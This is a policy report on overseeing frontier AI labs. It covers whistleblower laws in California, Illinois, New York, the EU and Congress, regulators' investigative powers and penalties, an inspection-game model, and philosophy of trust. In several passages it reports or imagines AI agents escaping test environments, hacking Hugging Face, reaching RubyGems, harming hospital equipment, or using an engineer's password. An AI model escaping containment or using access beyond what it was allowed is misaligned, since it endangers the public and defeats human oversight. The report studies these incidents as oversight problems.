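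Under SB 53, any employee can report a broken rule before anyone is hurt, and a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before it materialises. The San Francisco Public Press, which compared SB 53 with laws for aviation, cars and railways, was therefore too pessimistic in concluding that it protects people only after harm has occurred, except when a catastrophe is predicted. The definition of "critical safety incident" mostly requires harm, but the term determines which employees are covered and does not limit what they may report.

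The newspaper's complaint about who qualifies is stronger. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, but legislators removed those three groups in the first days of September 2025. It is unclear who counts as a "covered employee". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee may have to hire a lawyer to find out whether she qualifies, and the conclusion she reaches could still be wrong.

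#### Illinois and New York

Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* will protect the same narrow group for the same kinds of report from 1 January 2027. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients and requires an anonymous reporting channel. But the Act creates no right to sue, and its list of penalties does not mention retaliation. Its exemption of employees' reports from public records requests cites the wrong section, so a court may have to decide whether those reports are confidential.

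The state's general Whistleblower Act fills most of these gaps. It lets employees sue and protects those who, in good faith, tell the government or a supervisor about a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The danger does not have to be catastrophic or illegal. The AI bill, as the state Senate passed it, also extended this protection to reports of violations of the new AI law, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

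New York's RAISE Act lost its whistleblower section when lawmakers rewrote it, which Cooley calls a notable departure from California's approach. The omission matters less because the state's general whistleblower law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate), covers former employees and independent contractors, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even if no law is broken. Workers can report to a member of Congress or a state legislator. Tech Policy Press points out that under California's SB 53, it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority".

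New York requires people who report wrongdoing to go to their employer first and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. They can skip this step in several situations, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when they reasonably believe that a supervisor would destroy evidence.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. It lets people with a professional link to an AI company report suspected breaches of the AI Act and exchange messages with officials, anonymously if they wish. At first the tool offered confidentiality but little legal protection. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to such reports.

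The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer for their connection to the person who reports. This matters in an industry where couples often work at competing labs. The directive also protects people who go public if officials fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. But it covers only breaches of EU law or acts that defeat its purpose. National courts apply the directive, so an employee in San Francisco could use the tool and still depend on Californian law to keep her job.

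#### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that whistleblowers would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

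A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department did not act. According to Congress.wiki, the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and contracts could not waive these rights. Senators from both parties sponsor the bill, and 22 groups have endorsed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the bill was referred to a committee on 15 May 2025. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

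| Law | Whom it protects | Can they report a danger that breaks no law? | What a victim of retaliation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only a catastrophic one | Sue, with a favourable burden of proof |
| California, general law | All employees | No | Sue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Only a catastrophic one | Rely on the general law |
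| Illinois, general law | All employees | Yes | Sue |
| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Yes | Sue within two years |
| EU directive | Anyone with a work-related link, plus relatives and helpers | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU law | Use national courts |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes | Complain to the Department of Labor, then sue |

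### Three invented cases

#### An engineer who sees a required test skipped

A large lab in California promises in its framework to test each model's hacking ability before release. An engineer who maintains the test servers sees that nobody ran the test on a model that went on sale yesterday.

This is the easiest case, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. The engineer may tell a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or the Attorney General. If he is not a covered employee, the general law still protects him, but the company might not let him use its anonymous channel. If another team turns out to have run the test elsewhere, he is still protected as long as his belief was reasonable.

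In Illinois, an employee would find it harder to base the same report on a violation during 2027, because labs there do not have to follow a framework until 2028.

#### A researcher who thinks a lawful plan reckless

A researcher who works on making training faster learns that her lab will let an unreleased model run its servers for a month without human approval. The framework allows it, but she thinks the model might escape.

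An employee in California who tells the Attorney General about a lab's dangerous but lawful plan could be dismissed for it if she works outside the safety team, because she probably isn't a covered employee and has no violation to report. A colleague on the safety team would be protected for reporting the same plan, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific, substantial and large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. The chance of an event that has never happened is hard to estimate. The Attorney General also has no clear mandate to stop a lawful plan, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so even a protected report might achieve nothing.

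In New York she could raise the plan with her supervisor and, if the lab did nothing, go to the state. In Illinois she could go to the state directly. In Europe, her protection would depend largely on whether the plan breached the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. That duty is broad, so a reckless plan may well breach it. None of the three states' laws would clearly protect her if she posted her concerns online.

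#### A contractor who finds an unreported breach

A self-employed security tester finds that a California lab's AI agent escaped two months ago and disrupted a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient. The lab never reported the incident to the state, although SB 53 required it to.

The tester can report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. California's whistleblower laws do not stop the lab from ending the tester's contract. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a tester who had worked full-time for one lab for years might persuade a court to treat him as an employee, but he alone would bear the risk that the court disagreed. A 2016 federal law does protect him from liability for revealing a trade secret if he disclosed it in confidence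 to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

California's SB 53 does not protect contractors, including those whom labs hire to look for faults, because legislators removed them from the bill. New York law and the EU directive would protect these contractors from retaliation if either applied to their work. The simplest fix would be to restore contractors to SB 53. Protecting the staff of outside evaluators, who depend on labs for access, matters just as much.

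### Whether anyone has used the new channels

California's reporting channels opened in January 2026, but outsiders cannot tell how many people have used them or what happened as a result. SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. The California Legislature will receive anonymised summaries from January 2027. These will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so they may leave out complaints that stayed inside the companies.

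A low number of reports could mean that the labs behave well or that their employees are afraid. Officials' ability to handle a report also matters. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. They argue that companies improve their own policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously, and they want secure channels, strict confidentiality and prompt replies. SB 53 does not guarantee that the state will keep a whistleblower's identity secret.

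### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, as many as auditors (10%) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%) combined. The news media and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

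In 82% of the cases where the employee who reported the fraud was named, that person was fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Money seems to have made employees more willing to take this risk. In health care, where employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, they exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But the industries differ in other ways too, and the study could only count frauds that somebody discovered.

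The SEC has paid its own rewards since 2011. A person whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the agency had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million, though a few very large awards, including one of $279 million, raise that average. Because the agency pays only when the information contributed to a successful case, the total shows that insiders supplied evidence that investigators used, although some of the cases might have come to light without a tip.

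This scheme would work less well for AI under current penalties. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000, which may be less than the stock a researcher would lose by leaving. Retaliation would also cost the company little, because the state's labour commissioner can fine it no more than $10,000. Higher penalties would help, as would a reward fund that did not depend on the size of the fine. The SEC's scheme already covers some AI cases. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and an employee who showed that an AI company had misled investors about safety could qualify for an award.

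### What could go wrong

More protection will bring more mistaken reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. That volume could overwhelm a small state office. But AI labs employ thousands of people, while anyone in the world can send the SEC a tip, and officials can quickly set aside repeated or empty complaints. A report only opens an inquiry, so a reasonable mistake takes up some staff time and perhaps makes a manager's work unpleasant for a month. New York discourages baseless lawsuits by letting courts make the employee pay the employer's legal fees, though this may also deter people with good cases.

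Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that labs feared reputational damage and the exposure of proprietary information, and that protecting too many people would invite abuse. These are good reasons to control who receives a report, but weak reasons to limit who can make one. An engineer who tells the Attorney General about a skipped test reveals nothing to a competitor. The contractors California doesn't protect already know the companies' secrets, and without a safe official way to report, they have more reason to go to a journalist.

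Reports that contain security details need more care, because a state office is an attractive target for spies. A report might describe how a lab guards its model weights, or include instructions that a model produced for making a virus. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to consider the risks to cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to another part of government, but it has no rules for how his office should store the report. The state could accept a short first report without technical details and then inspect the sensitive material at the company.

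The loss of frankness inside labs is the hardest problem to solve. Researchers need to be able to write "I don't think this test works" without a lawyer reading it first. If managers come to see every such message as evidence in a future case, they may push staff to raise doubts only in unrecorded conversations, and auditors would then find less. Protecting only formal reports would not prevent this, because investigators can still demand informal messages.

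Good internal reporting channels can reduce the damage. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Better-run companies may attract more reports, so the channels may not explain the whole difference. Still, employees have less reason to take their concerns to the government if their lab responds to them early.

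## Investigations, legal demands and penalties

A tip from an employee gives an investigator a reason to ask questions. A legal demand obliges the company to answer them by a deadline, even on subjects it would rather avoid. California punishes false statements about catastrophic risk in a company's published reports, but the company can still leave out much that readers would want to know. An incomplete answer to a legal demand, however, can itself be an offence.

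The official reporting forms omit the date on which a company discovers an incident. In its own account of an escaped agent, a lab can write that it identified suspicious activity in July. An investigator can ask when any employee first saw evidence that the agent had reached the internet, and can demand the messages in which staff discussed it. If the lab answers "July" and the investigator finds an email from May discussing that evidence, the lab can face a penalty for its answer even if the escape broke no rule.

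A company can still read a question narrowly, withhold its lawyers' advice, or hand over the important email among a huge number of others. Investigators also have to know what to ask, so they depend on tips, audits and incident reports.

### The EU's enforcement steps

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, four main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The powers increase in severity, but the Commission does not have to use them all before it fines a company.

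| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91, request for information | Demand the documents the Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| Article 92, evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents leave compliance in doubt, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
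| Article 93, corrective measures | Require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Article 101, fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A request for information must include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. The company can also be liable for not answering. In practice, the Commission can send a second request if the company doesn't answer, and a fine comes only after that, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

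When the European Commission evaluates a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, or more. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so that the test questions stay secret.

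Before ordering corrective measures, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

A company facing a fine first receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply. It can see the evidence, though only its outside lawyers and experts normally see other parties' secrets. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out.

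The AI Office has less power to question people. Orrick (2024) noted that the Act, unlike the EU's other big digital laws, did not directly give the Commission power to interview model providers' staff or inspect their offices. Mondaq describes such powers for AI systems that the Office supervises, including products a company builds on its own model. The Office might therefore be able to question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT, but would have a weaker basis for questioning them about a research agent that never became a product.

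### The first EU requests

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, very probably on Monday 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already published an interview on 26 August in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had used the powers for the first time that week.

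One set of questions concerned safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

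The other set, on copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies in all, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv and Mondaq apply that figure to the copyright questions alone, so it is unclear how many labs had to answer questions about safety.

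The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiries to the summer's hacking incidents. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report.

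In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, an official says that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them. That contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint that Brussels had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brussels has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software.

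The Commission may still have to prove that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. It told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that using it against unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Benifei and three other members of Parliament say the current rules do not apply to research and testing. The Commission rejects this. A company resisting a fine would probably start by arguing that the Act does not cover testing, and only a court could settle the question.

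### California's subpoena

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's president signed the voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House.

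The subpoena also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected.

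The Hugging Face break-in only arguably meets SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, but Bonta can question OpenAI without first proving a violation. OpenAI's internal messages could show whether anyone there thought the company had to file a report, and whether its conduct in May and June matched its safety framework. If OpenAI refused to hand over the messages, Bonta could ask a court to order it to comply, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt.

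A subpoena could also have resolved the February dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had used the safety report released with the model to clarify the disputed clause. An investigator could have asked for dated documents showing whether staff had interpreted the clause that way for months or had started to shortly before launch.

### The Federal Trade Commission

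The FTC opened its own investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October and was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An executive who testifies has to explain on the spot why a test continued after an alert, whereas a lawyer can spend a week on a written reply. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime.

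Because the FTC has no AI statute, it would have to show that a company's practices were unfair or deceptive. That would be easy if a lab told customers its agents could not leave their test environment while its engineers were watching them do so. It would be harder if the lab was careless but made no such claim, though the agency could argue that the carelessness was unfair to consumers. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

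The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order that binds the company for up to 20 years, and it can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order. An FTC case against an AI lab might therefore matter most because it would let the agency punish later violations.

### How large a penalty has to be

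The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of an imaginary company that takes in $30 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 18 minutes |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 18 minutes, then 53 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $900 million | 11 days |
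| FTC | Generally nothing for a first deceptive statement; more than $50,000 for each violation of an order | Depends on the number of violations |

Whether a penalty deters misconduct depends on what the company gains by misbehaving and how likely it is to be caught. A company that weighs only money will comply when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is at least as large as the gain.

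Suppose the same company would gain $50 million by skipping a safety step and launching a few weeks earlier. A single fine of $1 million would not deter it, because it would still come out $49 million ahead if it were certain to be caught. A fine of $1 million a day for 100 days would total $100 million, and the company would comply if the chance of being caught were at least 50%. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million, and a chance of about 5.6% would be enough.

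A company is caught, in this sense, only if someone notices the violation, the authority brings a case, and the case succeeds. If the chances of these steps are 30%, 50% and 70%, the overall chance is 10.5%. That would be enough to deter the company under the European maximum, but far too low under the $100 million penalty. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, however. If the Commission fined the company a tenth of it, the chance of being caught would have to be about 56%.

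Possible damage to its reputation can deter a company even when the fine is small. If exposure would cost the company $200 million in lost customers and departing researchers on top of California's $1 million penalty, a 25% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. This works only if the state publishes what it finds.

### The inspection game

The chance of being caught, which the calculation so far treats as fixed, depends on how often a regulator chooses to inspect, and inspections cost money. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir survey the mathematics of this problem in *Inspection Games* (2002), with applications such as arms control and auditing. In a simple version, a lab decides whether to skip the safety step while a regulator decides whether to inspect, and neither knows the other's choice.

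Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always catches a skipped step in time to prevent harm. A skipped step that nobody catches costs the public $40 million on average. The lab gains $50 million by skipping the step and pays $100 million if caught. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lab completes the step | Lab 0, regulator −2 | Lab 0, regulator 0 |
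| Lab skips the step | Lab −50, regulator −2 | Lab +50, regulator −40 |

If the lab always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting to save its $2 million. The lab could then skip the step without being caught, so the regulator would start inspecting again, and the lab would go back to complying. Each side can exploit any fixed choice the other makes.

Both sides therefore do best by being unpredictable. The regulator inspects half the time, so on average the lab neither gains nor loses by skipping the step. The lab skips it 5% of the time, because at that rate the expected harm without an inspection (5% of $40 million) equals the $2 million cost of inspecting.

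If the penalty rises to $900 million, the regulator needs to inspect only about 5.6% of the time. The lab still skips the step 5% of the time, because that rate depends on the regulator's costs, not on the fine. In this model, the lab cheats less only if inspections become cheaper or the regulator cares more about the harm. If an inspection cost $1 million, the lab would cheat 2.5% of the time. Good record-keeping rules and staff who understand the material may therefore deter more violations than a higher fine would.

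The regulator can do better still by publicly committing to random inspections. If it announces that it will inspect a random 51% of launches, and the lab believes it, the lab always complies, because skipping the step would lose it $1 million on average. Inspections then cost about $1 million per launch on average, half the regulator's expected loss in the original game. The promise has to stay credible even after every lab complies, when a finance ministry will ask why the state is still paying for inspections. A legal duty to inspect at random would protect the budget.

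Real inspections can miss violations, and labs care about more than money. Still, the game explains why a regulator that acts only after a scandal will deter little misconduct the rest of the time.

### Small fines, slow cases and political pressure

The most common complaint is that fines are too small for companies of this size. This is a fair criticism of the state laws, whose penalties look like a minor business expense. It applies less to Europe, where the Commission can also remove a product from a market of about 450 million people. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act's proposed penalty for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days.

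Delay weakens a fine's deterrent effect. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $900 million fine due in five years is worth about $559 million today, so the chance of being caught needed to deter it would rise from 5.6% to about 9%. Getting an answer from a company can take months. In March 2024 the Commission asked Microsoft's search engine Bing about the risks of its generative AI under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It received no reply and in May issued a binding demand with a ten-day deadline, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context*. More recently, it accused the shopping platform Temu of failing to comply with several requests under its subsidy rules, Sorainen (2026) reports.

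Labs can replace a model before a case about it ends. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can then say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He thinks regulators should ask which powers would prevent the next incident, and suggests restricting models' internet access until the company fixes the problem. The Commission's power to act before opening proceedings could help, if the Commission is willing to use it on incomplete evidence.

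Formal demands also change who answers the regulator. On an informal call, an engineer may say that a monitoring tool misses a third of what it should catch. Once an incomplete answer can cost 3% of turnover, the company will route every reply through its lawyers, and the regulator may learn very little from the accurate answers it gets. Mondaq advises companies to review replies thoroughly in-house before sending them. Regulators can reduce the problem by keeping technical meetings separate from formal requests, though a company's lawyers will worry that anything engineers say in those meetings will shape the next request.

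Political pressure may be the greatest obstacle to enforcement in Europe. According to The New Indian Express, an unnamed EU official admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because it depends on their technology. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. US export controls had also delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months, so Washington can restrict the AI Office's access as well as threaten retaliation.

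American enforcers also face pressures, which can discourage or encourage cases against AI developers. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and the FTC's chairman also helps lead the president's AI task force, which relies on the labs' cooperation. California's Attorney General, by contrast, is elected, and a subpoena to a famous company attracts attention whether or not it leads to anything. Favouritism and showmanship would be easier to spot if enforcers published their reasons for opening or closing investigations.

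### Dialogue first, or early use of powers

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Starting with dialogue makes sense because the rules are new, and a lab may break one that nobody has yet explained. Dialogue is also quick and needs few staff, which suits the EU AI Office, whose safety team has only a few dozen people. A study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The private briefings in July also suggest that companies will share bad news with officials they know.

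Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind their letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If labs learn that a missed report leads to a friendly call, they will give reporting a low priority. Touzet wants the Office to concentrate its small staff on the few providers with the most capable models, and not wait for a major incident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says the August requests are a necessary first step but cannot enforce the Act on their own.

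The two sides agree on more than it seems, because a formal request takes little effort and is fairly mild. It creates a dated record and makes a false answer punishable, without accusing anyone of anything. The AI Office can send one early and keep talking to the company's engineers. The two sides disagree mainly about when to fine a company. Heavy fines for misjudging an uncertain risk would be hard to justify while the standards are still unsettled, but a company needs no further guidance to answer a letter truthfully or file a report on time.

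OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident would therefore be a sensible early case. The Commission has already said that the company should have filed a report, so it would not have to prove how dangerous the model was. A modest fine would cost OpenAI little, and if the Commission chose not to impose one and fully explained why in public, other labs would at least learn what to expect. The timing weakens the case, because the incident happened in May and the Commission could not fine anyone until August.

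## What trust is and how it forms

Tests, audits and legal demands reveal only part of what a developer knows. An official who has read every document the developer handed over must still decide what to believe about information nobody requested. People use "trust" to mean several attitudes, and a legislator should look for different evidence depending on which one she means.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

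The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as reliance on another's goodwill. People who trust someone accept that the person could harm something they care about, but expect that they won't. People can also rely on someone without trusting them, by planning on what they will do. Baier notes that Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk, might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but he would not have let them down.

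Confidence is weaker than trust. In the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's usage, people are confident when they expect no harm and never consider an alternative, as most people are when they cross a bridge. Trust involves seeing the risk and choosing to take it. Trustworthiness is a quality of the other party, who can have it even if nobody trusts them.

Suppose a state senator asks a witness, the head of safety at an AI lab, whether an unreleased model has ever left its test environment. The witness says no and promises to tell the state if it ever does.

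On Baier's account, the senator merely relies on the witness if she thinks fear of a perjury charge will keep the answer accurate. She trusts the lab if she thinks it wants the state to know about dangers. The difference matters most for questions she did not think to ask. If the model stayed inside but found and used an engineer's password, the witness's answer is still true. A lab that acts only from fear can leave the password out, while one with goodwill would mention it.

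Baier also asks what exactly one person entrusts to another. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if the intention was kind. Similarly, the senator may trust a lab to report its test results but not to decide how much risk the public should bear.

Goodwill is hard to attribute to a company, though. The witness may care about the public and still leave next month, and the directors also answer to shareholders. The political scientist Russell Hardin's account of trust as "encapsulated interest" suits companies better. In a passage from his 2002 book, quoted by InterPARES Trust, he explains that we trust people because they value their relationship with us and so have their own reasons to take our interests into account.

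On Hardin's account, the senator should look at the lab's incentives. The lab has reason to keep her good opinion if her committee will write next year's AI bill, and less reason if Congress is about to override state AI laws. She should also ask whether the lab would lose anything if she discovered a lie. But this account doesn't easily explain people who stay honest when honesty no longer benefits them, such as an employee who gives up shares to speak freely.

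Trusting people can also give them a reason to be trustworthy. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, argues that an act of trust conveys a good opinion of the person trusted, and that people who want esteem have a reason to keep that good opinion. The senator might therefore publicly praise a lab for disclosing a fault, to give it a reputation to protect. But a lab might welcome this praise even if it cared only about its reputation.

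The philosopher Onora O'Neill asks whether a party is trustworthy in a particular matter, rather than whether to trust it. REF's *O'Neill 1* summarises this as judging the party's competence, honesty and reliability in that matter. The senator might find the lab competent to run the test and honest about the result, but unreliable about telling the state promptly. She could then accept the result and write the lab's promise to report promptly into law.

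O'Neill also rejects the common aim of increasing trust. In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she mentions the savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their money. She argues that the aim should be to trust only the trustworthy. By that standard, a poll showing that voters trust AI companies more would not by itself be good news.

Her approach is the most useful of the three for a legislator because it identifies which evidence to collect, but it is also the hardest to apply. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because deception fails if others can easily detect it.

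### Whether "trust but verify" makes sense

Ronald Reagan made the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" famous while negotiating arms control with the Soviet Union. Taken literally, its two halves conflict. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, says that people with guarantees or proofs don't need to trust. In a later article quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier held that only people with limited knowledge and control can trust. If the senator had complete and authentic logs showing that the model never left its test environment, she would not need to trust the witness about it.

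"Trust, but verify" makes sense if an inspector verifies some of a lab's claims and trusts the lab about the others. Suppose a lab makes 200 factual claims and the inspector checks 20 of them at random. If 20 of the 200 were false, she would have about an 11% chance of finding no false claims. Finding none is therefore a good reason to believe that the lab is not wrong that often. But if only two claims were false, she would miss both 81% of the time, and one of them might concern the most dangerous model.

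Acting on a claim now and checking it later also makes sense. Under California's SB 53, a developer can release a model based on its own assessment, and the state can investigate afterwards. But the law gives every large developer this freedom, whatever legislators think of its motives. In Baier's terms, California is mostly relying on penalties and publicity rather than trusting developers.

Verification also depends on trust in the verifier. Few legislators can repeat an evaluator's tests, so they have to judge the evaluator's competence and independence.

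### Whether checking builds trust

The argument that checks build trust has five premises:

1. Officials should trust a lab only as far as they have evidence that it is trustworthy.
2. A lab's own assurances are weak evidence, because a dishonest lab would give the same ones.
3. An independent check tends to come out differently for honest and dishonest labs.
4. Officials can see the result and understand it.
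5. Checking a lab does not make it behave worse.

If all five hold, checks help officials trust the labs that deserve it. But officials may learn nothing from a badly designed check. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited passed clean and dirty ones alike.

O'Neill's work casts doubt on whether people can use the results. She says patients sign consent forms they cannot follow, and may trust a doctor less than if they had heard a simple, honest account. A system card hundreds of pages long could have the same effect on a legislator. O'Neill also notes that polls generally reported falling trust over the decades in which Britain and other countries demanded more accountability. The polls are weaker evidence than they seem, as she argued in 2002, because people who tell pollsters they distrust an institution often keep using it.

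#### The hidden costs of control

Some economists argue that checking can do harm. If people do good work partly out of goodwill, they may take a check as a sign that nobody expects goodwill from them, and they may stop acting on it.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with pairs of players. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received double the amount given. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum gift or leave the agent free.

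| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when left free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who disliked it saw it as a sign of distrust. The lowest minimum did the most damage, because it conveyed suspicion while forcing agents to give very little. In another version, the rules set the minimum at 10 and the principal had no say. Agents then gave more than when a principal chose the same minimum.

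Later experiments found a weaker effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the weak and medium versions four times, with 476 participants, and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs were usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from different countries as mixed and suggest that local institutions may affect how people react. Landry, Lange and colleagues found little support for such costs outside the laboratory, using data from nearly 3,000 households (*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*).

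A field experiment on Amazon's online labour market did find that control made workers perform worse. Researchers paid 693 people to extract information from photographs of lacrosse matches, and told some of them that a computer would limit how many pictures they could reject as unreadable. They deliberately made the limit ineffective, since anyone could get round it by typing nonsense. The limit reduced correct work by 5.5% on average, by 8.7% among those who had worked hardest beforehand, and by 20.5% on the hardest pictures.

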